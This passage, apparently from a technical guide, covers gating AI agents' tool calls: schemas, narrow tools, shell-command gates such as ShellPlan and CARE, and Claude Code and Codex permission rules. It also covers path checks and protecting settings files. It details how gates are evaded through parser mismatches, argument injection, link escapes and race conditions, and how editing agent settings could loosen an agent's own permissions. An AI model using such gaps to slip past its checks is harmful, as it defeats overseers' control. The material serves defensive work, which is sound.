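Output can violate even supported constraints. OpenAI promises output that matches the schema only for supported models and request configurations, and warns that it may not match if the model refuses or reaches its token limit. Cut-off arguments are particularly dangerous if a program tries to repair them. A path that loses its last part may name the folder above the intended one, so the gate should refuse incomplete calls rather than guess the rest. In October 2026 a user of the OpenAI community forum also reported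 that output from background requests did not follow a strict schema. The report is unconfirmed, but a gate that validates every call works whether or not it is true.

AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends both strict mode and a check just before the tool runs. Strict mode removes a large share of malformed calls, and the check catches errors that strict mode does not cover, such as a start date later than the end date. AWS also suggests an alarm for when validation failures rise, since that may indicate an attack or a configuration mistake. The alarm is more informative with strict mode on, because ordinary formatting errors no longer trigger it.

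### What a schema does to the model's errors

A schema may also help by showing the model what the tool expects. In March 2026, Sigdel and Baral tested this in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* by having an agent diagnose simulated software faults. One group of runs used prose descriptions of the tools, another used JSON Schema, and a third used JSON Schema with detailed error messages. They generated the prose and the schemas from the same definitions so that neither held more information.

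The schemas reduced the average number of invalid calls per run from 5.39 to 3.72, about 31%. Detailed error messages made no further difference. In the same runs, the average number of calls that fitted the schema but didn't help with the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03.

Part of that rise comes from how the study counted, since only calls that passed validation could count as unhelpful. Still, the model seems to have made about as many mistakes as before, with more of them passing the schema check.

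This pilot tested one model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which is tiny by current standards, on eight tasks, and the model solved none of them in any condition. The results therefore can't show whether schemas help an agent finish its work, and a model this weak may respond to a schema quite differently from one that a company would deploy. At most, the results weakly suggest that better schemas reduce errors of form, and that other checks are still needed to catch arguments that fit the schema but are wrong.

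### Narrow tools or one general tool

A developer can offer the same actions in several ways. For example, a home assistant could have separate tools for the thermostat, the lights and the locks, or a single `execute` tool with an `operation` parameter that selects the action.

Narrow tools are easier to protect. A tool that only deletes backups can require an age limit and set a minimum for it. In a general tool that also lists and restores backups, the age limit has to be optional because the other operations don't use it. JSON Schema's conditional rules can make it required only for deletions, but software support for them varies. Splitting a tool by an argument's value also helps. With separate `lock_door` and `unlock_door` tools, even a gate that checks only tool names can hold every unlock call for confirmation.

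Narrow tools would be less attractive if they were harder for models to use. Liu, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (September 2026). They took 168 simulated operations, mostly for homes, cars and calendars, and rewrote the tool definitions in up to 32 ways without changing what the tools could do. Eleven models attempted the same 2,748 tasks, and a run succeeded only if its executed actions exactly matched the correct ones.

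Merging all the tools of a domain into one reduced success by a median of 19 percentage points across the nine open models. Splitting tools, even into about ten times as many, largely preserved success. The layout of the merged tool mattered as much as the merging. When all the arguments were in one nested object, every model lost 19 to 73 points. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the strongest open models in the study, lost 1 point with a flat layout and 64 with the nested one.

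The type of failure also matters for safety. With fully merged tools, models mostly kept calling the old tool names. The environment rejected these calls, so the agent got stuck but did no damage. Another design hid the argument definitions until the agent asked for them, then accepted an object of any shape. It tended to fail silently by executing actions with wrong arguments. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of tasks with the ordinary tools and 7% with this design. Newer models did much better with it.

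The results carried over reasonably well to four existing benchmarks. Full merging lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score by 67 points on BFCL, one of the four, while splitting tools by their listed values lowered it by at most 7 points on any of them. Splitting by numeric range was less reliable and lowered the score by 23 points on another benchmark, AutomationBench. The agent in these tests got no error message after a rejected call and could not try again, so an agent that can retry may lose fewer points.

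Safety features can also make tools harder to use. Liu and colleagues tried a protocol that developers often choose for validation or auditing, in which the agent opens a transaction, writes each argument separately and then commits. Qwen3-4B's success rate fell to 28%. The same model did as well as it had with the ordinary tools when the design instead asked it to look up the user's wording first and then pass on the reference it received. Such a lookup could let the server return only references that the user is allowed to use, though the study did not test this.

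Most of the models were fairly small open models, and most of the tasks were synthetic. The study also measured task completion rather than harm. The case for narrow tools is strongest when the catalogue is short. The two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, did worst when they were given all 168 operations at once, so an agent with many narrow tools should probably be shown only those its current task needs. Narrow tools also give no protection if the agent still has an unrestricted shell.

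A developer who is unsure which design to choose can test the candidates on a sample of real tasks. Testing each design on about a hundred tasks produced a ranking close to that from the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Testing with short instructions generated from the schemas alone gave a correlation of only 0.57, partly because models often followed a protocol in a single call but not during a longer task.

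## Checking shell commands

A shell tool usually has one parameter, `command`, which accepts any string. A schema can limit the string's length but can do little else, because the string is a small program whose effects are hard to determine from its form. The shell also rewrites the string before running anything, so a gate that checks the original text is not checking what the computer executes.

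### What the shell changes

Suppose an agent tries to clear a build folder by sending `rm -r "$BUILD_DIR"`. The command contains a variable, `BUILD_DIR`, instead of a folder name. The shell replaces the variable with its current value before running `rm`, the program that deletes files. A mistake with such a variable led to the home-folder deletions that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026.

Variables are only one of several features that can hide what a command will do:

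| What the text contains | What the shell does before the program starts | What the text alone does not show |
|---|---|---|
| A variable | Inserts its current value | The value, which may be empty |
| A wildcard such as `*.txt` | Inserts the names of all matching files | Which files match at that moment |
| A command inside another command | Runs the inner command and inserts its output | What the inner command will print |
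| A redirection to a file | Opens the file, often emptying it, and sends output there | Where the path leads once the system follows any links |
| A separator such as `;` | Ends one command and starts another | Nothing, if the gate and the shell agree on where commands end |

The gate that checks a command and the shell that runs it don't always interpret it the same way. The gate has its own parser, and the shell's rules for quotes, escapes and line breaks are complicated enough that two parsers will differ on some inputs. The security company Adversa AI found that 10 of 11 open-source agents had guards open to attacks based on this mismatch, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared the verdicts of eight production coding agents with what the same commands did in a real shell, and found that every agent's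 checker approved some commands with prohibited effects.

Better parsing would fix only part of this problem, because each program interprets its own arguments after the shell has finished. A program for viewing or sorting text may have an option that writes a file or starts another program, so a gate that parses the command exactly as the shell does can still get its effect wrong.

### Replacing the shell with a narrower tool

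If an agent uses the shell for only a few jobs, the developer can give it a tool for each job and remove the shell. The *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a web security organisation, gives programmers similar advice. To create a folder, for example, a program should call its language's own function rather than send a command to the operating system, because nobody can manipulate that function into doing a different job.

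Suppose a developer finds that an agent working on an online shop uses `run_shell(command)` almost entirely to run tests. The developer could replace it with `run_tests(suite, timeout_seconds)`, using this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "suite": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["unit", "integration", "browser"]
    },
    "timeout_seconds": {
      "type": "integer",
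      "minimum": 10,
      "maximum": 900
    }
  },
  "required": ["suite", "timeout_seconds"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The tool's code builds the command itself:

```python
SUITES = {
    "unit": "tests/unit",
    "integration": "tests/integration",
    "browser": "tests/browser",
}

def run_tests(suite, timeout_seconds):
    return subprocess.run(
        ["/opt/tools/bin/pytest", "-q", SUITES[suite]],
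        cwd="/srv/shop",
        env=TEST_ENV,
        timeout=timeout_seconds,
        capture_output=True,
        text=True,
    )
```

The `suite` argument only selects an entry from a table that the developer wrote, so no text from the model reaches the command line. The developer also fixes the test program (pytest), the folder it runs in and the environment variables it receives. The schema permits 2,673 different calls, but they run only three different commands, apart from differences in the time limit.

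When the time limit expires, Python stops the program it started, but that program may have started others, and a finished version of the tool should stop those too.

Much of what the agent could do with a string is no longer possible:

| What a call can no longer express | What the user loses |
|---|---|
| One test, or a chosen few | Quick checks while fixing a bug, since the agent must run a whole suite |
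| Extra options for the test program | Detailed output, a debugger, or a stop at the first failure |
| Environment variables | Tests in another language, time zone or configuration |
| Filters on the output | Short results, so a long log may fill the model's context |
| Another folder or an older version of the code | Comparisons that show which change introduced a bug |
| Installation of a missing package | Unattended repair of a broken test setup |
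| Anything unrelated to tests | Improvised work, such as renaming files or reading logs |

A developer can restore some of this flexibility without bringing back the command string. If users mostly miss being able to run single tests, the developer could add a `test_id` parameter that accepts only identifiers the test program has listed. Each new parameter needs its own check, so it makes sense to add one only when users ask for it.

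The new tool can't delete a folder through its arguments, but it still needs a sandbox because tests are programs. If the agent can edit the test files, it can put any code in them and then call `run_tests` with a valid suite. Li built a command gate with formal guarantees, which don't cover test programs because they run the project's code. In a replay of real coding sessions, the gate admitted 398 commands under a read-only policy that also allowed pytest. Apart from routine updates to Git's index file, 44 of these commands had effects that the policy prohibited, and all 44 were pytest runs.

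### Passing a list of arguments

A general coding agent may need dozens of programs, too many for a developer to write a tool for each. The tool can then accept a program name and a list of arguments, and ask the operating system to start that program directly, without a shell:

```json
{
  "program": "wc",
  "args": ["-l", "notes; draft.txt"]
}
```

This call counts the lines in a file whose name contains a semicolon. The call passes the command as a list, so `wc` receives the whole name as one argument. In a command string, the semicolon would end the command unless the model had quoted it correctly. Dollar signs, asterisks and other characters with a special meaning in the shell are also ordinary text here, because no shell interprets them.

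MITRE's *CWE-88*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers programs that fail to properly separate the arguments in a command string. CWE-88 advises developers, where possible, to use functions that accept the arguments separately instead of building one string that contains both the command and its arguments. Parameterised database queries use the same idea.

The benefit disappears if the named program is a shell or a language interpreter, because one of its arguments can be a whole program. Li's gate holds all such programs. It also requires every program to come from outside the project folder, so that a file in the project can't take the place of a system program. A command may set only the environment variables for language, time zone and display, since a variable can change a program's behaviour as much as an option can.

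### Naming the programs and their options

Passing arguments as a list prevents a value from starting a second command, but the value can still change what the first command does. For example, a value meant as a file name can act as an option if it begins with a hyphen. This weakness is called argument injection. CWE-88 warns that developers who have blocked separate commands may wrongly assume that the program will process only the options they specified.

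The gate therefore needs a list of permitted programs and, for each program, a list of permitted options. The handbook *OS Command Injection* recommends the same two checks for ordinary software. A rule for `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, might look like this:

| Part of the call | What the gate accepts |
|---|---|
| Program | `/usr/bin/head` |
| Options | `-n`, followed by a whole number from 1 to 500 |
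| Files | Exactly one, inside the project folder |
| Anything else | Nothing |

To apply this rule, the gate has to parse options the same way `head` does. In `head -n 20 notes.txt`, the number 20 belongs to `-n`, and a gate that didn't account for this would treat it as a file name. Programs also differ in whether they accept combined short options or abbreviated long ones. Li tested 1,213 options to see whether the gate and the real programs agreed on which ones take the next word as their value. The final version had no mismatches, though an earlier one had nine.

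The number of files named in a command matters because some programs read from the first and write to the second. A rule that limits only the options would allow that write.

The gate should also mark where the options end. POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems that The Open Group publishes, includes guidelines on how programs should read their arguments. Under one of them, a program treats `--` as the end of its options and everything after it as ordinary values, even if a value starts with a hyphen. For a file called `-draft.txt`, the gate would pass this list:

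```json
["-n", "20", "--", "-draft.txt"]
```

The gate should insert the `--` marker itself, so that safety doesn't depend on the model including it. Some programs, including `echo`, don't treat `--` as the end of the options. For those, the gate can refuse values that begin with a hyphen, or add `./` to the name of a file in the current folder, as in `./-draft.txt`. The gate still needs a separate check on the path to confirm that `-draft.txt` is the right file.

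### Refusing what the parser cannot resolve

Many coding agents produce whole command lines, and a developer may be unable to change that. Li's gate, called ShellPlan, accepts a command line but never gives it to a shell. It works as follows:

1. It translates the string into a structured plan of programs, arguments and redirections. It understands only part of the language of Bash, a widely used shell, and holds any command that uses other features.
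2. It checks every program in the plan, including programs in nested commands, against the policy and a list of permitted options. These lists cover 20 common programs.
3. It fills in variables and wildcards itself, then checks the resulting arguments again, because their final values were unknown the first time.
4. It starts the approved programs directly.

The gate executes the plan it checked, so no second parser can interpret the command differently. It makes no assumptions about any part of a command it can't resolve.

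In Li's tests, the gate admitted none of 4,174 attack cases. In a separate test with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without the gate and in none with it. The gate typically added 1.28 milliseconds per task. The tests counted file changes and program launches, but not reads of confidential files. Li designed both the gate and the evaluation, and audits of two earlier versions had found 14 security flaws. These results are good evidence for the design, but they don't show that the current version has no flaws.

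The gate's effect on task completion depended heavily on the model. Six frontier models completed all 36 ordinary development tasks with and without the gate. Four smaller models completed 33 of 40 harmless tasks without the gate and 18 with it, partly because some tasks were deliberately written to call for shell features that the gate doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve held commands, so a model had to rewrite a held command or find another way.

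In 48 recorded sessions of real bug fixing, the gate admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. In 12 sessions from a different agent, it admitted none of 108, because that agent began every command with `cd`, which the gate didn't support. Across both sets, `cd`, which changes the current folder, and `nl`, which numbers lines, accounted for 198 of the 221 held steps. Developers may be able to remove most false blocks by finding the few commands the gate holds most often and adding support for them.

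Another approach is to estimate how dangerous each command is and let the rest through. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, first rewrite the command into a standard form without running it, then combine four scores, each between 0 and 1:

risk = w₁ × program + w₂ × path + w₃ × known pattern + w₄ × structure

CARE's program score reflects what kind of action the program performs, and its path score reflects which files the program touches and whether it writes to them. The other two scores cover known attack patterns and suspicious syntax. The total is a weighted sum of the four scores, with weights that add up to 1. CARE allows commands with a low total and refuses those with a high one. If the total falls in between, CARE refuses the command when any single score is high enough and otherwise passes it to a language model for a decision.

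On a test set of 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones, letting 53 through, and wrongly blocked three of the safe ones (0.9%). The language model judged only 23 commands. It corrected three false blocks but didn't catch any more dangerous commands.

These figures aren't comparable with Li's, which come from different tests, but they do show the drawback of each default. CARE lets an unfamiliar command run unless it finds evidence of danger. This interrupts users very little, but it allows about a quarter of the dangerous commands in this test. ShellPlan holds an unfamiliar command until someone adds support for it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues present CARE as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

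### How two coding agents write command rules

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, both let users write rules about shell commands. The documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Rules* describe two different notations. To allow commands that begin with `git log`, a Claude Code user adds this line to a list of allowed actions:

```text
Bash(git log *)
```

A Codex user writes:

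```python
prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "log"],
    decision = "allow",
)
```

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| What a rule matches | The text of the command, where `*` stands for any text, including spaces | The start of the argument list, where each position holds a fixed word or a few alternatives |
| Compound commands | Splits them at separators and requires permission for every part | Splits them only if they consist of plain words joined by simple operators |
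| Commands it can't analyse | Asks the user | Treats the whole script as one call to the shell and applies the rules to that |
| Conflicting rules | Deny wins over ask, and ask wins over allow | Forbidden wins over prompt, and prompt wins over allow |
| Effect of "allow" | The command runs without a question | The command runs without a question and outside the sandbox |

Both rules above check only the beginning of a command, so they allow `git log` with any options. Claude Code users can put more text around the `*`, but Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain arguments "fragile" and says that a rule is not a security boundary around a program. A user who needs a stricter check can write a hook, a separate program that Claude Code runs before the call and that can inspect the whole command.

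Both agents check each part of a simple compound command separately, so in `git status && npm test`, permission for one part doesn't cover the other. If the command also contains a variable or a redirection, Codex doesn't split it. A rule that allows `git status` then doesn't match, because the program being checked is the shell. This is cautious, but it makes a rule that allows the shell itself risky, because that rule would match every script Codex doesn't split.

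Claude Code analyses more of the shell's language. It applies deny and ask rules to commands nested inside other commands or loops, and it checks the target of a redirection against the user's rules for files. If a command begins by setting an unfamiliar environment variable, an allow rule for the program no longer matches, but a deny rule still does. A developer writing a new gate could copy this so that a doubtful match never gives permission.

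When rules conflict, both agents apply the strictest one, even if another rule is more specific. For example, if a user denies all commands for `aws`, which controls Amazon's cloud services, but allows the one that lists stored files, both agents will block the listing too. To permit only the listing, the user can allow it and write no rule for the other `aws` commands, so that the agent's default applies to them. In Claude Code's manual mode, the default is to ask the user for approval.

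The most important difference for safety is what "allow" means. In Codex, a single overly broad allow rule removes both the approval prompt and the sandbox. Li argues that approving a command should never loosen the sandbox. OpenAI describes Codex's rules as experimental, so this behaviour may change.

A Codex rule can include examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. In OpenAI's example, a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change, doesn't match when an option comes between `pr` and `view`. An author who had listed such a command as one that should match would learn of the mistake before relying on the rule. Other rule systems would do well to adopt this feature.

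### What an incomplete list achieves

A reasonable objection is that no list of safe options is ever complete, because programs have many options, new versions add more, and some options have effects that few users know about.

An allow list can be useful even if it is incomplete. Leaving out a safe option causes a false block, which the user notices and can report. When a ban list leaves out a dangerous option, the command runs and perhaps nobody notices. If a program has 60 options and an agent needs six, whoever writes the allow list has to understand those six. Writing a ban list means finding every dangerous option among the 60 and repeating the search after each update, whereas an allow list blocks new options until someone has reviewed them.

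In Li's tests, an early version of the gate checked programs but not their options, and it admitted 32 of 55 cases in which ordinary utilities had prohibited effects. The final version, which also checks options against lists, admitted none of them.

An allow list can still rest on wrong assumptions about what its permitted options do. Li's proof that approved commands stay within bounds assumes that each listed program behaves as its specification describes, which Li tested but could not prove. A permitted program may have a bug, or a settings file in the project may change what it does. For example, Git's settings can name other programs for Git to run, so Li's gate checks them before every Git command. Few developers will do this much work for every program they allow.

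A sandbox has to cover these cases. According to the University of Vermont's guidance, Claude Code checks its permission rules before a tool runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox's file limits on shell commands and every process they start. The account that runs the commands should also have few permissions because, according to MITRE's *CWE-78*, an attacker's command does more damage when it runs with special privileges. If the account for the shop's tests can't access customer records, a test can't delete them, even if the gate wrongly approves the command.

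## Checking file writes

A file-writing tool is easier to check than a shell because its request arrives as separate arguments, and no shell rewrites them before they take effect. A typical tool receives a location, some text and a way of writing it:

```json
{
  "path": "plans/march.txt",
  "content": "Call the plumber about the boiler.\n",
  "mode": "create"
}
```

| Argument | What can go wrong | What the gate checks |
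|---|---|---|
| `path` | The text ends up in the wrong file | Whether the path leads into the allowed folder, and whether the file there is protected |
| `content` | The text fills the disk, or another program later runs it as code | Its size and the type of file |
| `mode` (create, append or overwrite) | The text replaces something the user needed | Whether the file exists, and whether anyone has changed it |

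A schema can limit `mode` to three values and reject unusual characters in `path`, but it can't determine where the path leads, because that depends on the folders and links on the disk at the time of the write.

### Resolving the path

Suppose an agent may write only in `/home/ana/notes`. A sound check has five steps:

1. Resolve the requested path to its canonical form, following links and relative parts as the operating system would. If the file doesn't exist yet, resolve the folder that will hold it and add the new name.
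2. Refuse the call if the path can't be resolved, for example because two links point to each other.
3. Compare the canonical form with that of the allowed folder, one component at a time. A component is a single name between slashes.
4. Compare it with a list of protected files.
5. Open the file through a handle tied to the allowed folder, and write.

Suppose also that Ana's folder contains a link called `old`, which points to `/home/ana/archive/2024`. On Linux or macOS, the first three steps give these results:

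| Requested path | Canonical form | In the allowed folder? |
|---|---|---|
| `plans/march.txt` | `/home/ana/notes/plans/march.txt` | Yes |
| `plans/../todo.txt` | `/home/ana/notes/todo.txt` | Yes |
| `old/todo.txt` | `/home/ana/archive/2024/todo.txt` | No |
| `old/../todo.txt` | `/home/ana/archive/todo.txt` | No |

The last row shows why the gate can't simplify the path's text before following links. Two dots mean "the folder above", so a program that looks only at the text cancels `old/..` and gets a file in Ana's notes. Linux and macOS first follow the link `old` to the archive, then go up from there. Windows cancels the two parts (Neil, 2025, *Traversal-resistant file APIs*), so the gate has to follow the rules of the system it runs on.

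*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a KAIST study of eight coding agents, found that only one of the seven with their own file tools correctly handled links that lead outside the workspace.

Claude Code now checks both the path the model requested and the file it resolves to. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does, so a link can't extend a permission or get around a denial. If the requested path is a link, the write tool refuses and directs the model to the link's target. The model can then request the real file by name, and anyone who has to approve the call sees that name.

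### Comparing whole names

Many programs test whether a file is in a folder by checking whether the file's path starts with the folder's path. This fails for folders with similar names. The path `/home/ana/notes-archive/todo.txt` starts with the characters `/home/ana/notes`, but the file is in a different folder. In Python, the wrong test and the right one look like this:

```python
from pathlib import Path

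base = Path("/home/ana/notes").resolve()
target = (base / requested).resolve()

str(target).startswith(str(base))   # accepts notes-archive
target.is_relative_to(base)         # compares whole components
```

The filesystem server from the Model Context Protocol project had this fault. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) describes it as access to unintended files whose paths began with the name of an allowed directory, and lists 2025.7.1 as the fixed version. A later code change proposed by Christian-Sidak concerns a comparison that first adds a path separator to the allowed folder's name. With that separator, `/home/ana/notes/` is no longer a prefix of `/home/ana/notes-archive/`.

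That comparison caused a problem with Windows network folders. Their names could already end in a separator, and the program added a second one, so correct paths would not match. The proposed tests include a path in an allowed network folder that the server should accept. Comparing paths by component avoids both faults because it leaves out the separators. The 2025.7.1 release also fixed a flaw involving links inside allowed folders, which GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) covers.

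Letter case and Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, complicate the comparison further. An accented letter such as é can be one character or a plain e followed by a combining accent, and the two look identical on screen. With their usual settings, common systems differ on which names refer to the same file:

| System | `Notes` and `notes` | The two spellings of `café` |
|---|---|---|
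| macOS (APFS) | Same file | Same file |
| Windows (NTFS) | Same file | Different files |
| Linux (ext4) | Different files | Different files |

Administrators can change some of these settings, so a gate shouldn't infer them from the operating system's name. To check whether a target is inside the allowed folder, the gate can use identifiers from the file system. Unix systems give each folder a number that is unique on its disk, and the gate can check whether any folder above the target has the same number and disk as the allowed folder.

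The list of protected files needs a looser comparison than the list of allowed folders. When the gate fails to recognize a different spelling of an allowed folder, it blocks a legitimate write, but failing to recognize a protected file lets the write through. On every system, the gate can convert both names to one letter case and one Unicode form before comparing them. On Linux this will occasionally hold a write to a harmless file whose name differs from a protected file's only in capitalization.

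Windows allows further spellings of a path, including a short form of long names. Claude Code's check on commands that delete the home folder has recognised that short form only since version 2.1.292, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Windows also reserves some names, such as `NUL`, for devices, so a program that opens one doesn't get an ordinary file.

### Closing the gap between check and use

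Steps one to four check the disk's state at one moment. If another program replaces a folder with a link before step five, the tool writes to a different file from the one the gate approved. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use race. An agent can create the conditions for it by running a background command in the same folder while its file tool is writing. Neil mentions programs that unpack archives as another source of unexpected links.

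Resolving links more carefully doesn't help if the tool then opens the file by name. The Model Context Protocol's Python library includes a helper, `safe_join`, described in *path_security*, which raises an error if a path resolves outside the base folder. It is a good replacement for a hand-written comparison. In the recommended pattern, however, the server opens the returned path in a separate step, so the path's target can still change after the check if anything else can modify the folder.

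A handle closes this gap. It is the operating system's reference to a folder that a program has already opened, and on Unix it keeps referring to that folder even if someone renames it. The tool asks to open a file relative to the handle, and the check for escapes is part of opening the file. This resembles Hardy's capability, because the handle both identifies the folder and limits the program's reach. In the programming language Go, version 1.24 or later, creating a new file looks like this:

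```go
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/home/ana/notes")
if err != nil {
    return err
}
defer root.Close()

f, err := root.OpenFile(
    path, os.O_WRONLY|os.O_CREATE|os.O_EXCL, 0o600)
```

`OpenFile` follows links that stay in the folder and refuses paths that leave it. An ordinary folder handle is not enough to enforce this. According to the Go proposal for this feature, the older Unix call `openat` accepts such a handle but still permits absolute paths and links that lead outside the folder.

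Since version 5.6, Linux has offered the stricter behaviour through the `openat2` call (Linux man-pages, *openat2(2)*). With the option `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the kernel refuses to open a file if any step of the path leaves the folder. If something moves during the operation and the kernel can't confirm that a `..` stayed inside, the call fails with an error indicating that the program can try again. A gate should treat that error as a refusal unless a retry succeeds.

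The option also rejects every absolute link, even one that points back into the allowed folder, so some legitimate writes fail. The related `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` option instead treats the allowed folder as the filesystem root when resolving absolute paths. Refusing the write is usually better for an agent, because with a reinterpreted path it could write to a file that neither the model nor the user named. Developers can also forbid links altogether, but the manual warns against doing this indiscriminately because links are common.

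Go's version of handles doesn't prevent a path from crossing into another disk or folder that an administrator has attached inside the allowed one, though Linux has an option that does. It is also weaker on JavaScript platforms, because Node.js, which runs many JavaScript tools, has no equivalent of `openat`. The filesystem server in the advisories is a Node.js package, and tools like it need either a small helper program in another language or a sandbox that limits the whole process to the allowed folder.

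The handle also doesn't protect individual files inside the folder, so when the tool opens an approved file, Claude Code checks that the path still resolves to the approved location. A developer who copies this should open existing files without emptying them, check the location, and only then change the contents. Many programs empty a file as they open it to overwrite it, which would destroy the text before the check.

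### Protecting files inside the allowed folder

Some files inside an allowed folder contain instructions for other programs. A program may read such a file and run a command from it the next time the user opens the editor or commits a change to the project. An agent without shell access could therefore cause a command to run by editing a settings file.

The following classes come mostly from Anthropic's list for Claude Code:

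| Class | Examples | Why a write there needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own settings | `.claude`, `.mcp.json` | They can loosen the agent's permissions or name a program for it to start |
| Editor settings | `.vscode`, `.idea` | They can define tasks for the editor to run |
| Version control | `.git`, `.gitmodules`, `.husky` | Hooks are scripts that run when someone saves or fetches a version |
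| Shell start-up files | `.bashrc`, `.zshrc`, `.profile` | The shell runs them when it starts |
| Package and build settings | `.npmrc`, `.cargo`, `gradle-wrapper.properties` | They can change where software comes from and what runs during a build |
| Development containers | `.devcontainer` | They can specify commands to run when the environment starts |
| Secrets and service addresses | `.env` | A changed address can send a program's data to another service |

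The last class comes from *Permission modes*, which covers the data company Snowflake's own agent. Snowflake also requires approval for edits to `package.json`, the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies and scripts. Anthropic's list omits it, perhaps because a coding agent edits this file whenever it adds a dependency. Both choices are defensible, since `package.json` can contain commands that run during installation, but users who are often asked about routine edits learn to approve them without reading.

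A list of file names can't cover every settings file, because users can keep settings anywhere. Claude Code therefore also protects any settings file the user named when starting the session. If a settings file is a symbolic link, it protects the file the link points to as well. It exempts some files that the agent needs for its own work, such as plans and notes.

Protection also has to work when users grant broad permissions. In Claude Code, an allow rule in a settings file can't approve a write to a protected path in advance, because the protected-path check runs first. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, most modes then ask the user or send the write to a second model for review. The mode for unattended runs with pre-approved tools refuses it, and the mode that bypasses permissions allows it. Snowflake applies the last pattern that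 matches, so a user who adds a broad approval at the end of the list may cancel an earlier protection without noticing.

GitHub (2025) announced a similar confirmation for its coding assistant, Copilot, in September. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that this approval doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands and other tools, and that automatic approval modes can bypass it. Similarly, Claude Code's file rules don't cover a script that opens a file itself. If an agent can run programs, the sandbox has to protect the same files.

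Even a complete list of blocked paths would leave the project's source code writable, because a coding agent has to change it, and source code also runs later. For agents with narrower work, the developer can instead list the few places where the agent may write. An agent that drafts documentation might need only `docs/` and files ending in `.md`. As with permitted command options, a missing entry then only blocks a legitimate write.

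### Limiting size, type and overwriting

The guard in Yoker, a small agent project, combines path checks with limits on file size and a filter on file extensions. A size limit set with JSON Schema's `maxLength` counts characters, not bytes. A character can take up to four bytes in UTF-8, so a limit of one million characters allows a file of up to about 4 MB.

Appending also makes a limit on each call insufficient. A hundred calls that each add 1 MB satisfy a 1 MB limit and leave a 100 MB file. The gate should check the resulting size:

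existing size + added bytes ≤ maximum size

An extension filter is useful because many programs use a file's extension to decide how to treat it. The filter doesn't check the file's contents, and some of the most important files, including `.bashrc` and `Makefile`, have no ordinary extension. It should therefore list the extensions it accepts and refuse everything else. The tool can also create files without execute permission. This prevents accidental execution, but an interpreter can still read the file and run the code in it.

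The three ways of writing carry different risks:

| Mode | What the user can lose | A suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Nothing, if the tool never replaces an existing file | Fail if anything already has that name |
| Append | No old text, but a retry may add the same text twice | Check whether the first attempt succeeded before retrying |
| Overwrite | The file's previous contents | Require a saved copy and an unchanged original |

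For "create", the tool should check that the name is free and create the file in a single step, because another program could take the name between two separate steps. The `O_EXCL` option in the Go example makes the operating system do this.

For "overwrite", when the model reads a file, the agent program can record a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. If the file's hash is different when the model tries to write, the user or another program has edited the file, and the tool should make the model read it again. The agent program should store the hash so that the model can't supply a wrong one.

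A sharp fall in size is another reason to hold an overwrite. If a model is asked to change one paragraph of a 400-line file and returns 12 lines, it may have replaced the rest with a placeholder. A developer could hold any overwrite that removes more than half of a file. The threshold is arbitrary, and deliberate cuts will trigger it, but a person can judge each case quickly from a diff.

### Keeping earlier versions

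A write can pass every check and still contain the wrong text. In a staged write, the tool puts the new text in a temporary file in the same folder, saves a copy of the old file, and then renames the temporary file to the final name. On Unix systems the rename replaces the old file in one step, so other programs read either the old text or the new text, never a mix. The rename must also go through the folder handle. The first version of Go's folder handle couldn't rename files, so developers should check that their version can.

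The saved copies need to be somewhere the agent can't write, or one mistaken deletion could remove both the file and its backups. A staging folder must contain actual copies of the files and no links to the originals. In the accident that TechRadar described, links in a test folder led to the live files.

VS Code lets a user keep or undo each pending edit. In supported sessions, checkpoints can also restore affected files to an earlier state, according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*. The list of pending edits includes only those made with supported edit tools, and Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* tells users to review changes from terminal commands and scripts separately. Git can help with those changes, but it restores only what someone has saved to it, so work in progress may have no earlier version. In its automatic mode, Claude Code checks for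 such work before a command that would discard it and passes the result to the model that reviews the command.

Keeping earlier versions is most useful for documents and source code, where the damage is usually limited to the text. It helps less with protected files such as shell start-up files. Restoring one doesn't undo any commands it has already run, so the gate has to hold the write before it happens.

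## Checking requests to run code

A tool that runs code usually takes a single string, and the string is a complete program. For example, if a user asks for revenue by region, the model might send:

```json
{
  "code": "import pandas as pd\nsales = pd.read_csv('/data/sales.csv')\nprint(sales.groupby('region')['revenue'].sum())"
}
```

This program opens a sales file with pandas, a Python library for working with tables, and prints a total for each region. A schema can require `code` to be text and limit its length, but it can't ensure that the program leaves the user's files alone. No other check on the text can guarantee that for every program either.

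### Why no check can predict every program

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever deletes a file.

No detector can tell, for every program, whether running it will delete a file. Suppose one could. Take any program P that only does arithmetic, and add a last line that deletes a file. The new program deletes the file exactly when P finishes, so the detector would also show whether P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

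A checker can still classify many programs correctly, especially short ones. Among the programs it can't classify, it has to reject some harmless ones or allow some harmful ones.

A time limit makes the question easier. A computer can always find out whether a program deletes a file in its first 30 seconds on given data, but the general method is to run the program for that long. It makes sense to do that where a deletion does no harm.

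### What a gate can check before the run

| Check | What it catches | What it leaves open |
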